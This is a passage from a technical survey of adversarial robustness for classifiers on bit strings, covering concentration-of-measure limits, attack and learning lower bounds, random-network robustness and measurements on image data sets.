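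Those figures come from proofs that are not optimized to save samples, and an actual attack could use far fewer. With these values λ is about 0.03, so the attacker has to detect a 3% relative change in a chance of about 1%. With roughly 100,000 completions, the sampling noise is about as large as the change. Repeating this at 10,000 positions takes at least a billion tests. This is feasible for an attacker who can run both the classifier and the correctness test on their own computer, but not for one who has to send each string to a remote service or ask a person to label it.

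### Why the search has to look far away

MUCIO finds a string close to the input, but most of the strings it tests are far from it. Etesami and colleagues proved that no efficient method that works for every error region can avoid this.

Their proof uses a randomly chosen region. For example, let s be a secret random string of 10,000 bits, and let the errors be all strings that match s in at most 5,000 positions, which is about half of the cube. If the input matches s in 5,050 positions, an attacker who flips 100 positions reaches an error only if at least 75 of them were matches. An attacker who doesn't know s has less than a one in a million chance of choosing such positions.

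The probability shrinks rapidly as n grows. If the region covers half of the cube and every guess is within n^(1−c) flips of the input for some constant c > 0, any list of polynomially many guesses prepared in advance contains an error for at most half of the inputs, plus a vanishing share. To succeed, the list's length would have to be exponential in some power of n.

Choosing each guess after seeing the previous answers doesn't help if every guess is within the permitted budget. The search ends at the first guess that is an error, so every earlier answer is "not an error". The attacker could therefore have written the whole list of guesses in advance, and the same lower bound applies.

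Strings outside the budget are informative because their answers vary. Among uniformly random strings, 50.0% of those that match s in the first position are errors, compared with 50.8% of those that don't. The attacker can detect this difference with tens of thousands of random strings, and can learn about s one position at a time.

The lower bound applies to methods that must work for arbitrary regions using only yes/no answers. An attacker who knows more about the classifier can sometimes do better. For example, if the classifier is known to be a monotone conjunction, n queries reveal the entire rule.

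### What the attacker needs to have

Under the error-region definition, the attacker's test needs the ground truth as well as the classifier. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody call their attack black-box because it needs only the outputs of these two functions and random input samples. But for most tasks nobody has a program that correctly labels every string, and if one existed, the defender could use it in place of the classifier.

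Mahloujifar and Mahmoody point out that their method also applies under the prediction-change definition, where the attack is more realistic. If a filter labels a constant share of random strings "allowed", the attacker can make those strings the target set and test for membership just by running the filter. The attack finds a nearby string with a different label, but the correct label may have changed too.

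The attacker can sample uniform bits by tossing fair coins, but for other product distributions they have to draw each coordinate with the right probabilities.

The same method can corrupt training data. Each of the m training examples takes the place of a bit, and the target set consists of the training sets that lead to a particular bad result, such as a mistake on one chosen input. If this result already has probability at least 1/m^a for some constant a, MUCIO makes it almost certain by replacing √m examples, up to logarithmic factors, with other correctly labelled ones. The attacker must run the learning algorithm many times.

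Etesami and colleagues extended their result to some continuous spaces by converting points into bit strings and back. For independent Gaussian coordinates, with distance measured as the sum of absolute changes, this gives a bound of the same order as for bits. The result is weaker for straight-line distance. On a sphere of radius 1, their algorithm moves a point by about n^(−1/4), up to logarithmic factors, but errors exist at a distance of order n^(−1/2). They didn't settle whether an efficient search can close this gap.

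### When computational limits protect a classifier

Because of MUCIO, a defender whose inputs have independent bits can't rely on the search being too hard, unless the initial error is extremely small. For other inputs, the difficulty of the search can protect the defender. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (Garg, Jha and colleagues, 2019) constructs a classification task that is safe from polynomial-time attackers but not from attackers with unlimited computing power.

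Their construction uses digital signatures. The owner of a secret key can compute a short tag for any message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the tag. Producing a valid tag for a new message without the secret key is believed to be infeasible. Garg and colleagues start with any task whose classifier h has a small error α but is vulnerable to a few bit flips, and change it as follows:

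1. For every input x, generate a new pair of keys and sign x with the secret key.
2. Attach the signature and the public key to x. Store the public key in an error-correcting code, which allows anyone to recover the original key even if an attacker has flipped a constant fraction of the bits in the code.
3. The new classifier recovers the key and checks the signature. If the signature is valid, it outputs h(x). Otherwise it outputs a special symbol to report tampering, and the attack fails.

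An attacker who can flip fewer bits than the code can correct can't replace the public key, so changing x requires forging a signature. The risk against polynomial-time attackers therefore stays at α plus a negligible amount, even if they can flip a constant fraction of the bits. An attacker with unlimited time can flip the few bits of x that fool h, try every signature until one is valid, and write it over the old one. Because the signature is short, this adds only a power of log n to the number of flips.

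This doesn't contradict the result about MUCIO, because the bits of these inputs aren't independent. Once the attacker has changed x, the only valid completions have a new signature, a new key or both. A random completion with a new key would differ from the original input in too many places, and a completion with the old key requires forging a signature. Etesami and colleagues also have a version of their theorem for dependent bits, but there the attacker interferes while the string is being generated, and the later bits adjust to each change.

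Garg and colleagues used the corrupted-instance definition of a successful attack and also required that the classifier not detect the tampering. They gave a second construction for classifiers that must always output a label. It repeats the signature many times so that the attacker can't alter every copy. The risk is almost zero against polynomial-time attackers and about 1/2 against unlimited ones, which is no better than guessing when the task has two labels.

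A classifier can have this kind of protection only if some computational problems are hard. Garg and colleagues proved that if polynomial-time attackers do noticeably worse than unlimited ones on a task whose inputs are easy to sample, then one can generate logical formulas that almost always have a solution that no efficient algorithm can find. Their examples require signatures, which ordinary images and emails don't have. They left open whether computational hardness can protect a classifier on practical tasks such as image recognition.

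## How close to the limit do actual classifiers come, and can a robust one be learned?

Harper's theorem implies that a typical input is at most order √n bit flips from the error region, but a particular classifier can be much easier to attack. The simplest comparison uses prediction-change robustness, the average number of flips needed to change the output on a uniformly random string.

### One bit, parity and majority

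A rule that copies one bit of the input and a parity rule are both balanced, meaning that each label covers half of the cube. For both, the average number of bit flips needed to change the output is exactly 1, because flipping the copied bit or any bit that parity counts always changes the output.

The majority rule outputs 1 when more than half of the bits are 1. If n is odd and the string has X ones, the attacker needs |X − n/2| + 1/2 flips to change the output. The average of |X − n/2| is about √(n/(2π)), or 0.40√n, so with about 10,000 bits the attacker needs about 40 flips on average.

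No balanced classifier does better. Take any balanced classifier on an odd number of bits.

1. A string with output 0 needs more than r flips exactly when it lies outside the r-neighbourhood of the strings with output 1.
2. The strings with output 1 make up half of the cube. By Harper's theorem, their r-neighbourhood is at least as large as that of a ball of the same size, which consists of the strings with at most (n−1)/2 ones. This limits how many strings with output 0 can need more than r flips.
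3. The same limit holds for strings with output 1.
4. The two classes of the majority rule are balls of radius (n−1)/2 around opposite corners, so majority reaches both limits at once, for every r. The average distance is the sum, over all r, of the share of strings that need more than r flips, so majority has the largest possible average.

When n is even, the majority rule can tie. The first half of the simplicial order then consists of the strings with a majority of zeros among the last n−1 bits, so the best balanced classifier ignores one bit and takes the majority of the others. With 10,000 bits, changing its output takes 40.4 flips on average.

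Robustness depends on how many bits influence the output. Changing the output of a majority vote over 101 bits takes 4.5 flips on average, however many other bits the string contains. For a vote over 5,001 bits of a 10,000-bit string, the average is about 29, which fits the earlier finding that a region can grow slowly without resembling a ball.

The comparison makes sense only between classifiers with similar class sizes, because a classifier that gives nearly every string the same label can be much more robust than majority.

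### Random deep networks

Parity and majority are designed by hand. De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd (2018), in *Random deep neural networks are biased towards simple functions*, asked what a typical neural network does on bit strings. They wrote each bit as −1 or 1 and drew every weight from a normal distribution. The sign of the network's output was the label. They estimated the distance from a fixed string x to the nearest string with a different label as follows:

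1. Let z be the size of the output at x, in standard deviations. If the hidden layers are infinitely wide, the outputs at x and at a string h flips away are jointly normal, with a correlation of about 1 − 2Fh/n. The constant F depends on the architecture.
2. The probability that the second string has the opposite label is then about exp(−nz²/(8Fh)).
3. When h is close to √n, there are about exp(½h ln n) strings at distance h.
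4. Multiplying the two gives the expected number of strings with the opposite label. It changes from almost zero to enormous at h = (z/2)·√(n/(F ln n)).

The average of z is √(2/π), so the average distance is √(n/(2πF ln n)). F is at most 1 for networks that use ReLU, the common activation function that replaces negative numbers with zero, so their average distance is at least √(n/(2π ln n)).

When F = 1, this is the majority rule's 0.40√n divided by √(ln n). In a random network with no hidden layers, the extra factor arises because the bits have unequal influences on the outcome, unlike in the majority rule, and the attacker flips the most influential ones. If the influences follow a normal distribution, the largest √n of them are about √(ln n) times the standard deviation.

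| Number of bits | One bit, or parity | Random ReLU network, from the formula with F = 1 | Best balanced classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 1.9 | 4.5 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 4.8 | 13.1 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 13.1 | 40.4 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 107 | 399 |

If the calculation gives an expected number of differently labelled strings close to zero, there are almost certainly none. A large expected number doesn't guarantee that a typical network has any, because a few unusual networks could raise the average. Experiments provide the evidence that strings with the other label do appear at this distance.

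De Palma and colleagues tested networks with two hidden layers of n neurons each, for which F = 1. At each length, they took 1,000 random strings, each with a new random network, and repeatedly flipped the bit that moved the output furthest towards zero. The results matched the predicted growth from about 100 bits upwards, with a fitted constant of 0.405 where the theory gives 0.399. An exhaustive search on 50, 100 and 150 bits gave similar results. At 100 bits, it found a differently labelled string one flip away in 38.3% of cases, against 35.8% for the step-by-step method.

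The exhaustive results for 100 bits imply an average distance of at least 2.2, above the 1.9 in the table. Distances are whole numbers, and rounding up adds about half a flip, just as the exact figure for majority includes an extra 1/2.

Random ReLU networks are often far from balanced, so majority isn't quite the right standard for them. In the two-layer network, the outputs for two unrelated strings have a correlation of about 0.49, which implies that about a fifth of such networks assign the same label to at least 90% of all strings. Under Harper's theorem, an unbalanced classifier can have a larger average distance to the decision boundary than a balanced one. Averaged over the class sizes these networks produce, the limit is about 0.56√n, or 56 flips with 10,000 bits. A typical random network reaches about a quarter of that.

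This is still much better than a classifier that labels strings by coin toss, for which one well-chosen flip is nearly always enough. Networks also resist random flips much better than chosen ones. In simulations, changing the label took about n/3 random flips on average, or roughly 3,300 with 10,000 bits.

These results are for untrained networks, and training can remove the property completely. De Palma and colleagues point out that a network trained to return the last bit of its input has a distance of 1. They also trained 400 networks to tell odd from even handwritten digits, using MNIST images converted to 784 black or white pixels. Average test accuracy was 98.8%, and the average distance on random strings stayed close to the 4.33 flips the formula predicts. In a similar experiment with 20 networks, the average distance was 10.47 for correctly classified test images and 2.30 for misclassified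 ones. Digits aren't uniformly random strings, so Harper's theorem doesn't limit the distance for them.

In *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Random Deep Neural Networks*, De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd (2020) extended the lower bound to real-valued inputs and to networks with convolutions, pooling and skipped connections. The sum of the absolute changes needed to alter the label is at least of order √n, up to logarithmic factors. They say the constant isn't sharp, and it is too small to be useful at ordinary input sizes. For a fully connected network and an input of 10,000 bits, each −1 or 1, the theorem guarantees with probability 1/2 that a total change of up to 0.32 won't alter the label. Flipping one bit is a change of 2, so the theorem doesn't rule out one flip changing the label of every input. It rules out label changes from single flips only for inputs with more than about 1.2 million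 bits.

Their experiments support the growth rate better than the constant. They also trained networks on MNIST and on CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs. Training left the typical distance for images from the data set almost unchanged on MNIST and reduced it by roughly a factor of three on CIFAR10. They conjecture that a similar guarantee holds for trained networks, under some assumptions about the training data.

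When each coordinate can take any real value, Shamir, Safran and colleagues (2019) argue in *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples*, an attacker who wants a particular label from a network with m classes should expect to change only about m coordinates. By contrast, a bit has only one other value, so each flip has a limited effect.

### Learning without knowing the distribution

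These averages measure how hard it is to change an output, but not whether the new output is wrong. Low error-region risk requires a classifier that correctly labels the strings near a typical input, and a learner usually has only random examples to find one with.

The standard theory of this problem is probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. The learner knows that the ground truth c belongs to some class of rules and receives random inputs with their correct labels. With probability at least 1−δ, it must output a classifier h with error at most ε. In 2019, Gourdeau and colleagues replaced the error in this framework with the error-region risk at budget r. They call a class efficiently robustly learnable if the number of examples needed is at most polynomial in n, 1/ε and 1/δ. The classifier h doesn't have to belong to the same class as c.

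PAC learning normally requires the learner to succeed for every input distribution. Gourdeau and colleagues proved that this is impossible for robust learning, even if the attacker can flip only one bit. For example, suppose that c is either "output the first bit" or "output the second bit", and that the first two bits of every input are equal. The two rules then agree on every example, so no amount of data can tell the learner which is correct. If the attacker flips the first bit, the rules disagree on the new string, so any classifier is wrong about it under one of them. The learner's robust risk is therefore at least 1/2 for one of the two rules, even though its ordinary error is zero under both.

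The general proof works for any two rules that agree on some strings and disagree on others. Changing a string where they agree into one where they disagree, one bit at a time, must lead from some string z where they agree to a neighbour where they disagree. The proof uses a distribution in which each relevant bit has only a tiny probability of differing from its value in z. If there are 100 relevant bits, each with a one in a billion chance of differing, there is a 90% chance that a million examples all match z on those bits and so give no information about which rule is correct. Nearly every new input also matches z on those bits, so a single flip takes it to a string where the rules disagree.

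The only exceptions are classes with one rule, or with two rules that disagree on every string. A single example is enough to tell two such rules apart.

This argument does not use Harper's theorem, since the error region can have probability zero. The attacker succeeds because it can create strings that the learner never sees. Under the corrupted-instance definition, the label of a training example also applies to every string within the attacker's budget, so the learner can add those strings to its data. Gourdeau points out that Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro used this to prove that robust learning is possible for every distribution, provided some rule in the class has zero corrupted-instance risk. Under the error-region definition, the learner does not know the labels of those strings.

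### Monotone conjunctions and a budget of log n

Under the uniform distribution, every string is equally likely, so this kind of trap can't arise. But Gourdeau and colleagues showed that even monotone conjunctions become hard to learn robustly once the budget grows faster than log n.

1. Take two monotone conjunctions with 2r variables each and none in common. Each outputs 1 on only 2^(−2r) of all strings. If the learner has far fewer than 2^(2r) random examples, they very likely all have label 0, whichever rule is correct.
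2. In at least half of all strings, at least r of the 2r variables on a given list equal 1. The attacker can turn on the rest with at most r flips. One rule then outputs 1, while the other nearly always still outputs 0.
3. The learner's classifier gives one output for the altered string, so it is wrong under one of the two rules. For at least one of them, its risk is at least about 1/4.

In 2022, Gourdeau and colleagues gave an explicit lower bound in terms of the adversary's budget r. For every constant κ below 2, a learner needs at least 2^(κr) random examples once n is large enough. If r grows faster than log n, this number grows faster than any polynomial in n. The bound also applies to every class that includes the monotone conjunctions, such as linear threshold rules.

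Gourdeau and colleagues proved that FIND-S, which starts with a full list of variables and removes some, learns robustly against a budget of order log n under all log-Lipschitz distributions. In these distributions, flipping one bit changes a string's probability by at most a constant factor α. The uniform distribution has α = 1. Product distributions also qualify if the probability of a 1 in every position is between 1/(1+α) and α/(1+α).

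The proof treats short and long conjunctions separately. If c has few variables, examples with label 1 are common enough for FIND-S to learn c exactly, so the attacker has no errors to reach. If c has many variables, FIND-S may keep some variables that are not in c, but it never removes one that is. Its classifier can therefore be wrong only on strings where c outputs 1, and a typical input has too many zeros among the variables of c for the attacker to flip them all.

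Suppose that inputs are 1,024 uniformly random bits, that an adversary can flip up to log₂ 1,024 = 10 of them, and that the learner must achieve a risk of at most 1% with probability 95%. If c has 35 or more variables, the probability that an input is within 10 flips of making c output 1 is at most 0.83%, so FIND-S meets the target without learning anything. If c has 34 or fewer, about 340 billion examples are enough to find it exactly.

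A much smaller number of examples is not enough. Suppose two conjunctions have 34 variables each and none in common. With fewer than about 20 billion examples, the probability that every example has label 0 under both is above 10%. When this happens, the learner's risk is at least 1.2% for one of the two. So for at least one of the conjunctions, the learner has more than a 5% chance of ending up with a risk of 1.2% or higher.

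| What the learner must achieve with 1,024 bits | Random examples |
|---|---|
| An ordinary error of 1% | 71,000 are enough |
| An ordinary error of 0.16% | 450,000 are enough |
| A risk of 1% against 10 flips | at least 20 billion, and 340 billion are enough |

The middle row is the error at which Harper's theorem would allow a risk of 1% against 10 flips, if the errors formed a ball. A learner can reach that accuracy fairly easily, but it can't make its errors form a ball. When it misses a long conjunction of d variables, its errors are the strings with ones in those d positions. These strings have a total probability of 2^(−d), but a random string is on average only d/2 flips away from them.

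This is why a budget of log n is already too much for a learner, while Harper's theorem allows distances of order √n. Suppose a learner has a million examples of 10,000-bit strings. An error region fixed by 24 positions has a probability of about 6 in 100 million, so there is only about a 6% chance that any of the examples falls in it. At least half of all inputs are within 12 flips of this region, whereas a ball with the same probability would be about 265 flips from half of the inputs. More generally, n^a examples can easily all fall outside a region fixed by slightly more than a·log₂ n positions, and an attacker can reach that region by flipping about half of those positions.

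Harper's theorem applies to every classifier with a given error, even one chosen by someone who knows the ground truth, while Gourdeau and colleagues' result concerns only the worst ground truth in a class. A learner can do much better on others. If the conjunction in the example has 8 variables, FIND-S needs only about 5,000 random examples to learn it exactly with 95% probability, after which no number of flips can cause an error.

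Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody later used concentration of measure to prove a different lower bound on the number of examples. As Gourdeau and colleagues describe it, the bound is exponential in r²/n, so it becomes useful only when the budget r is at least about √n. It covers a somewhat wider range of classes.

### Parities, majorities and decision lists

Some classes are robustly learnable against any number of flips, because random examples are enough to identify the rule exactly. Gourdeau's thesis proves this for parity functions under log-Lipschitz distributions and for majority functions under the uniform distribution. Under the uniform distribution, any two different parities disagree on half of all strings, so each example eliminates half of the remaining wrong parities on average. With 10,000 bits, about 10,005 examples identify the right parity with 95% probability.

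Flipping any relevant bit changes the output of a parity function, so parity is as fragile as possible under the prediction-change definition. The new output is still correct, however, so parity is one of the easiest classes to learn robustly under the error-region definition.

A majority function outputs the majority value of an unknown subset of the bits. Each bit in the subset agrees with the label slightly more than half of the time (about 50.4% for a subset of 9,999 bits), and the other bits agree exactly half of the time. A learner can detect this difference in every position with between one and two million examples.

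Most classes lie between these extremes. A decision list is a sequence of tests, and the first test that an input passes determines its label. In a k-decision list, each test is a conjunction of at most k conditions on single bits. In 2022, Gourdeau and colleagues proved that k-decision lists are robustly learnable against log n flips under log-Lipschitz distributions, for every fixed k.

For this they needed a result in the opposite direction to Harper's theorem, which gives the least that a set must grow. They proved that certain sets with a small enough probability can't grow much after log n flips. The strings on which two k-decision lists disagree are a union of sets, each defined by a list of clauses that must all hold. Each clause requires at least one of k or fewer conditions to be true. The proof is by induction on k and has two cases:

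- If a set has many clauses with no variables in common, a typical input violates too many of them for the attacker to repair.
- Otherwise, a small number of variables appear somewhere in every clause. Fixing the values of these variables leaves clauses with at most k−1 conditions, and the induction applies to each possible choice of values.

An ordinary learning algorithm with a much stricter error target is therefore enough. The number of examples it needs is polynomial in n and 1/ε, but the exponents are very large. Under the uniform distribution, the exponent of 1/ε is on the order of 8^k·2^(2k²), which is 32 for k = 1 and about 16,000 for k = 2. Gourdeau and colleagues suggested that an algorithm designed for robustness might need far fewer examples.

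They also left open the broader question of whether an algorithm that learns a class efficiently in the ordinary sense always learns it robustly against log n flips under the uniform distribution. Their results for every class they had studied suggested that it does. They considered linear threshold rules the natural next case.

Computing time can be an obstacle even when there are enough examples. In 2019, Gourdeau and colleagues started with any class that is hard to learn in a reasonable time, repeated each input bit 2k+1 times, and added the correct label as an extra bit. An ordinary learner can copy the extra bit. An attacker with k flips can change that bit but not the majority in any block of repeats, so the correct label stays the same. A robust learner therefore has to work out the label from the blocks, which means solving the original hard problem. The result holds under both the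 error-region and the corrupted-instance definitions.

### Learning with queries

The lower bounds assume that the learner receives only random examples. If it can choose strings and ask for their correct labels, it can identify a monotone conjunction with n queries, using the method described earlier for attackers. In the example with 1,024 bits, 1,024 queries replace at least 20 billion random examples. The resulting classifier has an empty error region, so an adversary cannot cause an error with any number of bit flips.

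These queries use strings about n/2 flips from a typical input, which people may be unable to label. If the learner can query only strings near the random examples, the exponential requirement returns. Gourdeau's thesis proves that under the uniform distribution, a learner of conjunctions needs at least on the order of 2^r of these local queries. Almost any string near a random example still has zeros among the variables of a long conjunction, so the answer is 0 whichever conjunction is correct.

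The thesis's other kind of query, which checks whether h and c agree everywhere near a training example, is more powerful. At distance 1, it immediately distinguishes the rule that copies the first bit from the rule that copies the second, because the counterexample it returns has different values in those two positions.

The result depends on whether the query covers everything the attacker can reach. Gourdeau proves that if the query distance is smaller than the attacker's budget, a learner who must handle every distribution still fails on monotone conjunctions and any class that contains them. If the two distances are equal, robust learning under every distribution is possible for many classes, including linear threshold rules on the hypercube. However, the learner then needs help from someone who can find any mistake within the attacker's reach and knows the correct label there.

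## Does the limit hold when inputs are not uniformly random?

Harper's theorem is about the number of strings in a set, which determines the set's probability only when all strings are equally likely. The √n limit still holds, with a somewhat larger constant, whenever the coordinates are independent, but it can fail completely when they depend strongly on each other.

### Independent coordinates

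The proof from McDiarmid's inequality requires only that the bits be independent, so its two-term formula for the number of flips applies to every product distribution. If a bit equals 1 with probability 90%, revealing a 0 changes the expected distance to the error region nine times as much as revealing a 1, but the two expectations still differ by at most 1. With 10,000 coordinates and an initial error of 1%, an attacker needs at most 211 changes to reach an error from half of all inputs, compared with 117 for uniform bits.

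Mahloujifar and colleagues pointed out in 2018 that the result covers any product space, so a coordinate can be a byte or a block of pixels instead of a bit, and each can have its own distribution.

In *Concentration of Measure and Isoperimetric Inequalities in Product Spaces*, Talagrand (1994) proves bounds by induction on the number of coordinates. The induction never identifies the best set, so it works for any product distribution, but the constants can be slightly too large. The only technique he knew that gives exact inequalities is to rearrange a set step by step into the best possible shape, as compression does for Harper's theorem.

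Talagrand also describes an extension by Milman and Schechtman in which changes to different coordinates use up different amounts of the attacker's budget. If changing coordinate i uses α_i, the sum of the squares of the α_i replaces n in the bound. For example, suppose 5,000 coordinates have α_i = 1 and another 5,000 have α_i = 3. The sum of squares is 50,000, so the typical scale rises from 100 to about 224. The budget that is enough to reach an error from half of all inputs also slightly more than doubles, to about 471.

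### Coordinates that depend on each other

Suppose every bit is a copy of one fair coin toss. Each bit on its own is still fair, but the only possible inputs are all zeros and all ones. If a classifier errs only on the all-zeros string, its error is 1/2, and an attacker who receives the all-ones string has to flip all n bits. The proof fails at the first bit, which determines the whole string, so its value changes the expected distance by n instead of 1.

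Weaker dependence weakens the limit less. Suppose that each bit copies the previous one with probability 0.9 and takes the opposite value otherwise. Changing one bit affects the bits after it, but the effect is multiplied by 0.8 at each step, so the expected number of bits affected, including the first, is at most 1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + … = 5. The expected distance after a bit is revealed can therefore vary by at most 5 depending on that bit's value, and the numbers of flips in the two-term formula grow at most fivefold. For an error of 1%, about 1,050 flips out of 10,000 bits suffice to reach half of all inputs, or about 10,500 out of a million. The limit is still of order √n, but the strings have to be long before it becomes a small share of the bits.

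According to *Obtaining Measure Concentration from Markov Contraction* (2007), Marton proved the first result for dependent coordinates in 1996. It covered contracting Markov chains, which are sequences like the one above in which each value depends only on the previous one and the influence of any value dies away. Later results use mixing coefficients, which measure how much a change in one coordinate alters the distribution of later ones. *Concentration inequalities for dependent Random variables via the martingale method* proves such a bound for Hamming distance and notes that concentration often follows when the coefficients decay fast enough.

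Whether the limit holds depends more on a bit's total influence on the other bits than on its influence on any one of them. Let S be the number of ones in a string minus the number of zeros, and let each string have probability proportional to exp(0.75·S²/n). Each bit then has only a weak direct influence on any other, and one flip changes a string's probability by a factor of at most about 20. The distribution is therefore log-Lipschitz, and under such distributions FIND-S learns monotone conjunctions robustly against an adversary who can flip order log n bits. But the small influences add up, so a string drawn from this distribution nearly always has either about 93% ones or about 93% zeros. If a classifier errs on exactly the strings with more zeros than ones, a typical string with mostly ones is about 4,300 flips from an error when n = 10,000.

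### Inputs that occupy a small part of the cube

Dependence among the input bits usually means that most strings never occur. Suppose the inputs are spread evenly over 2^(n/2) strings, a fraction 2^(−n/2) of the cube. By Harper's theorem, the slowest-growing set of this size is a ball of radius about 0.11n, and expanding it to cover half of the cube takes about 0.39n flips. For 10,000 bits, that is about 3,900 flips.

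Even a neighbourhood that covers half of the cube doesn't guarantee a successful attack, because that half can easily contain none of the inputs. To guarantee success on most inputs, the neighbourhood must leave out fewer strings than half the number of inputs. For an error region made up of 1% of the inputs, Harper's theorem guarantees this only after about 0.78n flips.

The guarantee is now too weak to be useful, but that alone doesn't make the classifier robust. Two sets of 2^5,000 strings, each with 10,000 bits, illustrate the difference:

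- In one set, the first 5,000 bits are always 0 and the rest are uniformly random. Harper's theorem applies to the 5,000 free bits, so a classifier with an error of 1% has a mistake within about 82 flips of half of the inputs. This is fewer than for the full cube.
- The other set is an error-correcting code, a set of strings chosen to be far apart. By the Gilbert–Varshamov bound, a standard result in coding theory, there is a code with 2^5,000 strings in which any two differ in at least 1,100 positions. After up to 549 flips, a string is still closer to its original codeword than to any other, so a classifier can recover the original exactly.

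The contrast is easier to check with a first-order Reed–Muller code whose codewords have 1,024 bits, one for each 10-bit pattern. Each subset of the 10 positions gives two codewords. The first has a 1 for every pattern with an odd number of ones in those positions and a 0 for every other pattern, and the second is its inverse. The 2^10 subsets therefore give 2,048 codewords. Any two differ in exactly 512 bits, or in all 1,024 if one is the inverse of the other.

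Suppose the inputs are random codewords, and the correct label of any string is the label of its nearest codeword. A classifier also finds the nearest codeword, but it stores the wrong label for 20 of the 2,048 codewords, so its initial error is about 1%. After 255 flips, an input is at least 257 flips from every other codeword, so the classifier recovers the right one and the risk stays at about 1%. At 257 flips the risk rises to 100%, because the attacker can move any input closer to one of the 20 mislabelled codewords than to its own.

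The limit also applies to the same classifier, with the same correct labels, on uniformly random strings of the same length. If ties between codewords are split evenly, the classifier errs on about 1% of these strings. At that error rate, at least half of all 1,024-bit strings are within 38 flips of an error. Most of them lie hundreds of flips from any codeword, so they never occur as inputs.

Any three bits of a random Reed–Muller codeword are independent and fair, so checking the bits three at a time wouldn't reveal the difference between the two distributions. The dependence appears only in groups of four or more.

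### When can a robust classifier exist?

*Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (Pal, Sulam and Vidal, 2023) gives a general condition that data must meet for a robust classifier to exist, using the corrupted-instance definition and measuring changes by straight-line distance. If some classifier has a risk of at most δ against changes of size ε in n dimensions, then at least one class has at least 1 − δ of its probability in a region of volume at most C·exp(−nε), where C is the volume of the region that the classifier labels as that class.

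The proof considers the points that are safe from attack, meaning those more than ε inside the region with their label. Removing a layer of thickness ε from a high-dimensional region leaves almost none of its volume. For example, a ball in 10,000 dimensions that loses 1% of its radius keeps only about 2 parts in 10^44 of its volume. If most of a class is safe, most of the class must lie in the small volume that remains.

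Pal, Vidal and Sulam (2024), in *Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization*, proved a version for attackers who can change up to r coordinates by any amount, so the budget r is a Hamming distance. The volume is now at most a constant times exp(−r²/n). Their proof applies Talagrand's inequality to the region where the classifier gives other labels. The condition barely restricts the data when r is about √n, because the exponent is then about −1, but restricts it severely when r is a fixed fraction of n.

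Harper's theorem gives a sharper version for bits. Suppose two classes are equally common and a classifier of 10,000-bit strings has a risk of at most 1% against 500 flips. At least one label covers no more than half of the cube. Fewer than one string in 10^23 can have that label and be more than 500 flips from every string with the other label. At least 98% of the class with that label must lie among those strings.

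Small volume isn't sufficient, because two classes might occupy the same small region, so the sufficient condition also requires the classes to be separated. Each class k needs a region S_k that contains at least 1 − δ of its probability, and at most γ of the class's probability may lie within distance 2ε of the other classes' regions. A classifier that gives label k to everything within ε of S_k, except where these enlarged regions overlap, then has risk at most δ + γ. The proof in the 2024 paper works for any distance. The Reed–Muller codewords satisfy the condition for a budget of 255 flips with δ = γ = 0, because codewords with different labels are at least 512 flips apart.

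Pal and colleagues originally called the small-volume property "concentration", which is confusing because concentration of measure is what makes classifiers vulnerable. The 2024 paper renames it "localization" and illustrates the difference with points spread evenly over the cube [0,a]^n. As a shrinks, the points become more localized because they occupy less of the unit cube. But their concentration of measure stays exactly the same when distance is the number of coordinates that differ. The strings with 5,000 frozen bits are a discrete version of this example.

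The necessary condition can also hold when the data is spread widely. If 95% of pictures show dogs and 5% show cats, a classifier that always answers "dog" has a 5% risk against any attack, however widely the pictures are spread. The constant C is then as large as it can be, so the condition implies little about the data. The sufficient condition guarantees that a robust classifier exists but doesn't provide a way to learn one.

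### Measurements on images

Most attempts to test whether natural data are structured enough to escape the limit have used images. Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody left the question for future work in 2018. In *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019), Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues estimated the lowest attacked risk that any error region with a given initial error could have.

Searching over all possible regions would give misleading results, because one can always draw a complicated region that contains 1% of the sampled images and comes close to few others, but we could infer nothing from it about new images. They therefore considered only regions with simple shapes, such as everything outside a fixed number of boxes. They proved that the estimate converges to the true value if the number of boxes and the sample size grow together at suitable rates.

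To find a good region, they grouped the most densely packed training images into clusters, drew a box around each cluster and treated everything outside the boxes as errors. They also searched for regions made of balls for changes measured by straight-line distance. The results below are for test images and cover some networks that other researchers trained to be robust. Pixel values run from 0 to 1.

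| Images and permitted change | Error of the region found | Its attacked risk | Error of a robust network | Its attacked risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, each pixel by up to 0.3 | 1.35% | 8.28% | 1.20% | 10.70% |
| MNIST, straight-line distance of 1.5 | 1.08% | 2.12% | 1.00% | 20.00% |
| CIFAR-10, each pixel by up to 8/255 | 14.22% | 29.21% | 12.70% | 52.96% |

Geometry might explain most of the risk in the first row but only about half in the last. The gap on CIFAR-10 is wider at a smaller initial error, where one region with an error of 5.94% has an attacked risk of only 18.13%. The search may not find the best region, so the unavoidable risk could be lower still. However, a classifier with such an error region may not be learnable. The figures show that concentration of measure doesn't force the networks' vulnerability, but not whether a better training method would remove it.

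These experiments didn't limit how many pixels could change. The 2024 paper on sparse changes did, using a classifier called Box-NN, which works like the nearest-codeword classifier with boxes in place of codewords. Box-NN gives an image the label of the nearest box, where distance is the number of pixels whose values fall outside the box's range. If the nearest box with a different label is m pixels further away, an attacker must alter at least m/2 pixels to change the label.

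For at least half of the MNIST test images, Box-NN gives the right label and guarantees it against any change to 13 of the 784 pixels. The best earlier method that Pal and colleagues compared it with reached 12. On Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothing pictures, Box-NN reached 22, compared with 16 for the one earlier method they tested. For 784 uniformly random bits and an error of 1%, the limit for half of all inputs is about 33 flips. The certificates are therefore too small to show that these images are exempt from a limit of order √n, but they are only lower bounds on the true distances. They also depend on the images being simple, because suitable boxes are harder to learn on more complicated data.

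On the black-and-white digits, which are truly discrete inputs, De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd's average of about 10 flips is also well below the uniform limit of 33. Because their network reaches only a third of that limit, the result doesn't show whether a network could exceed it on the digits.

### Does higher resolution make images easier to attack?

The theory for uniform data predicts that longer inputs are easier to attack, relative to their size. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested this in June 2026 by reducing the same images to different resolutions, which changes the number of dimensions but not the subject. They used photographs of vegetable seeds in 15 classes, photographs of food in 30 classes, and synthetic pictures classified by which of 10 image generators made them.

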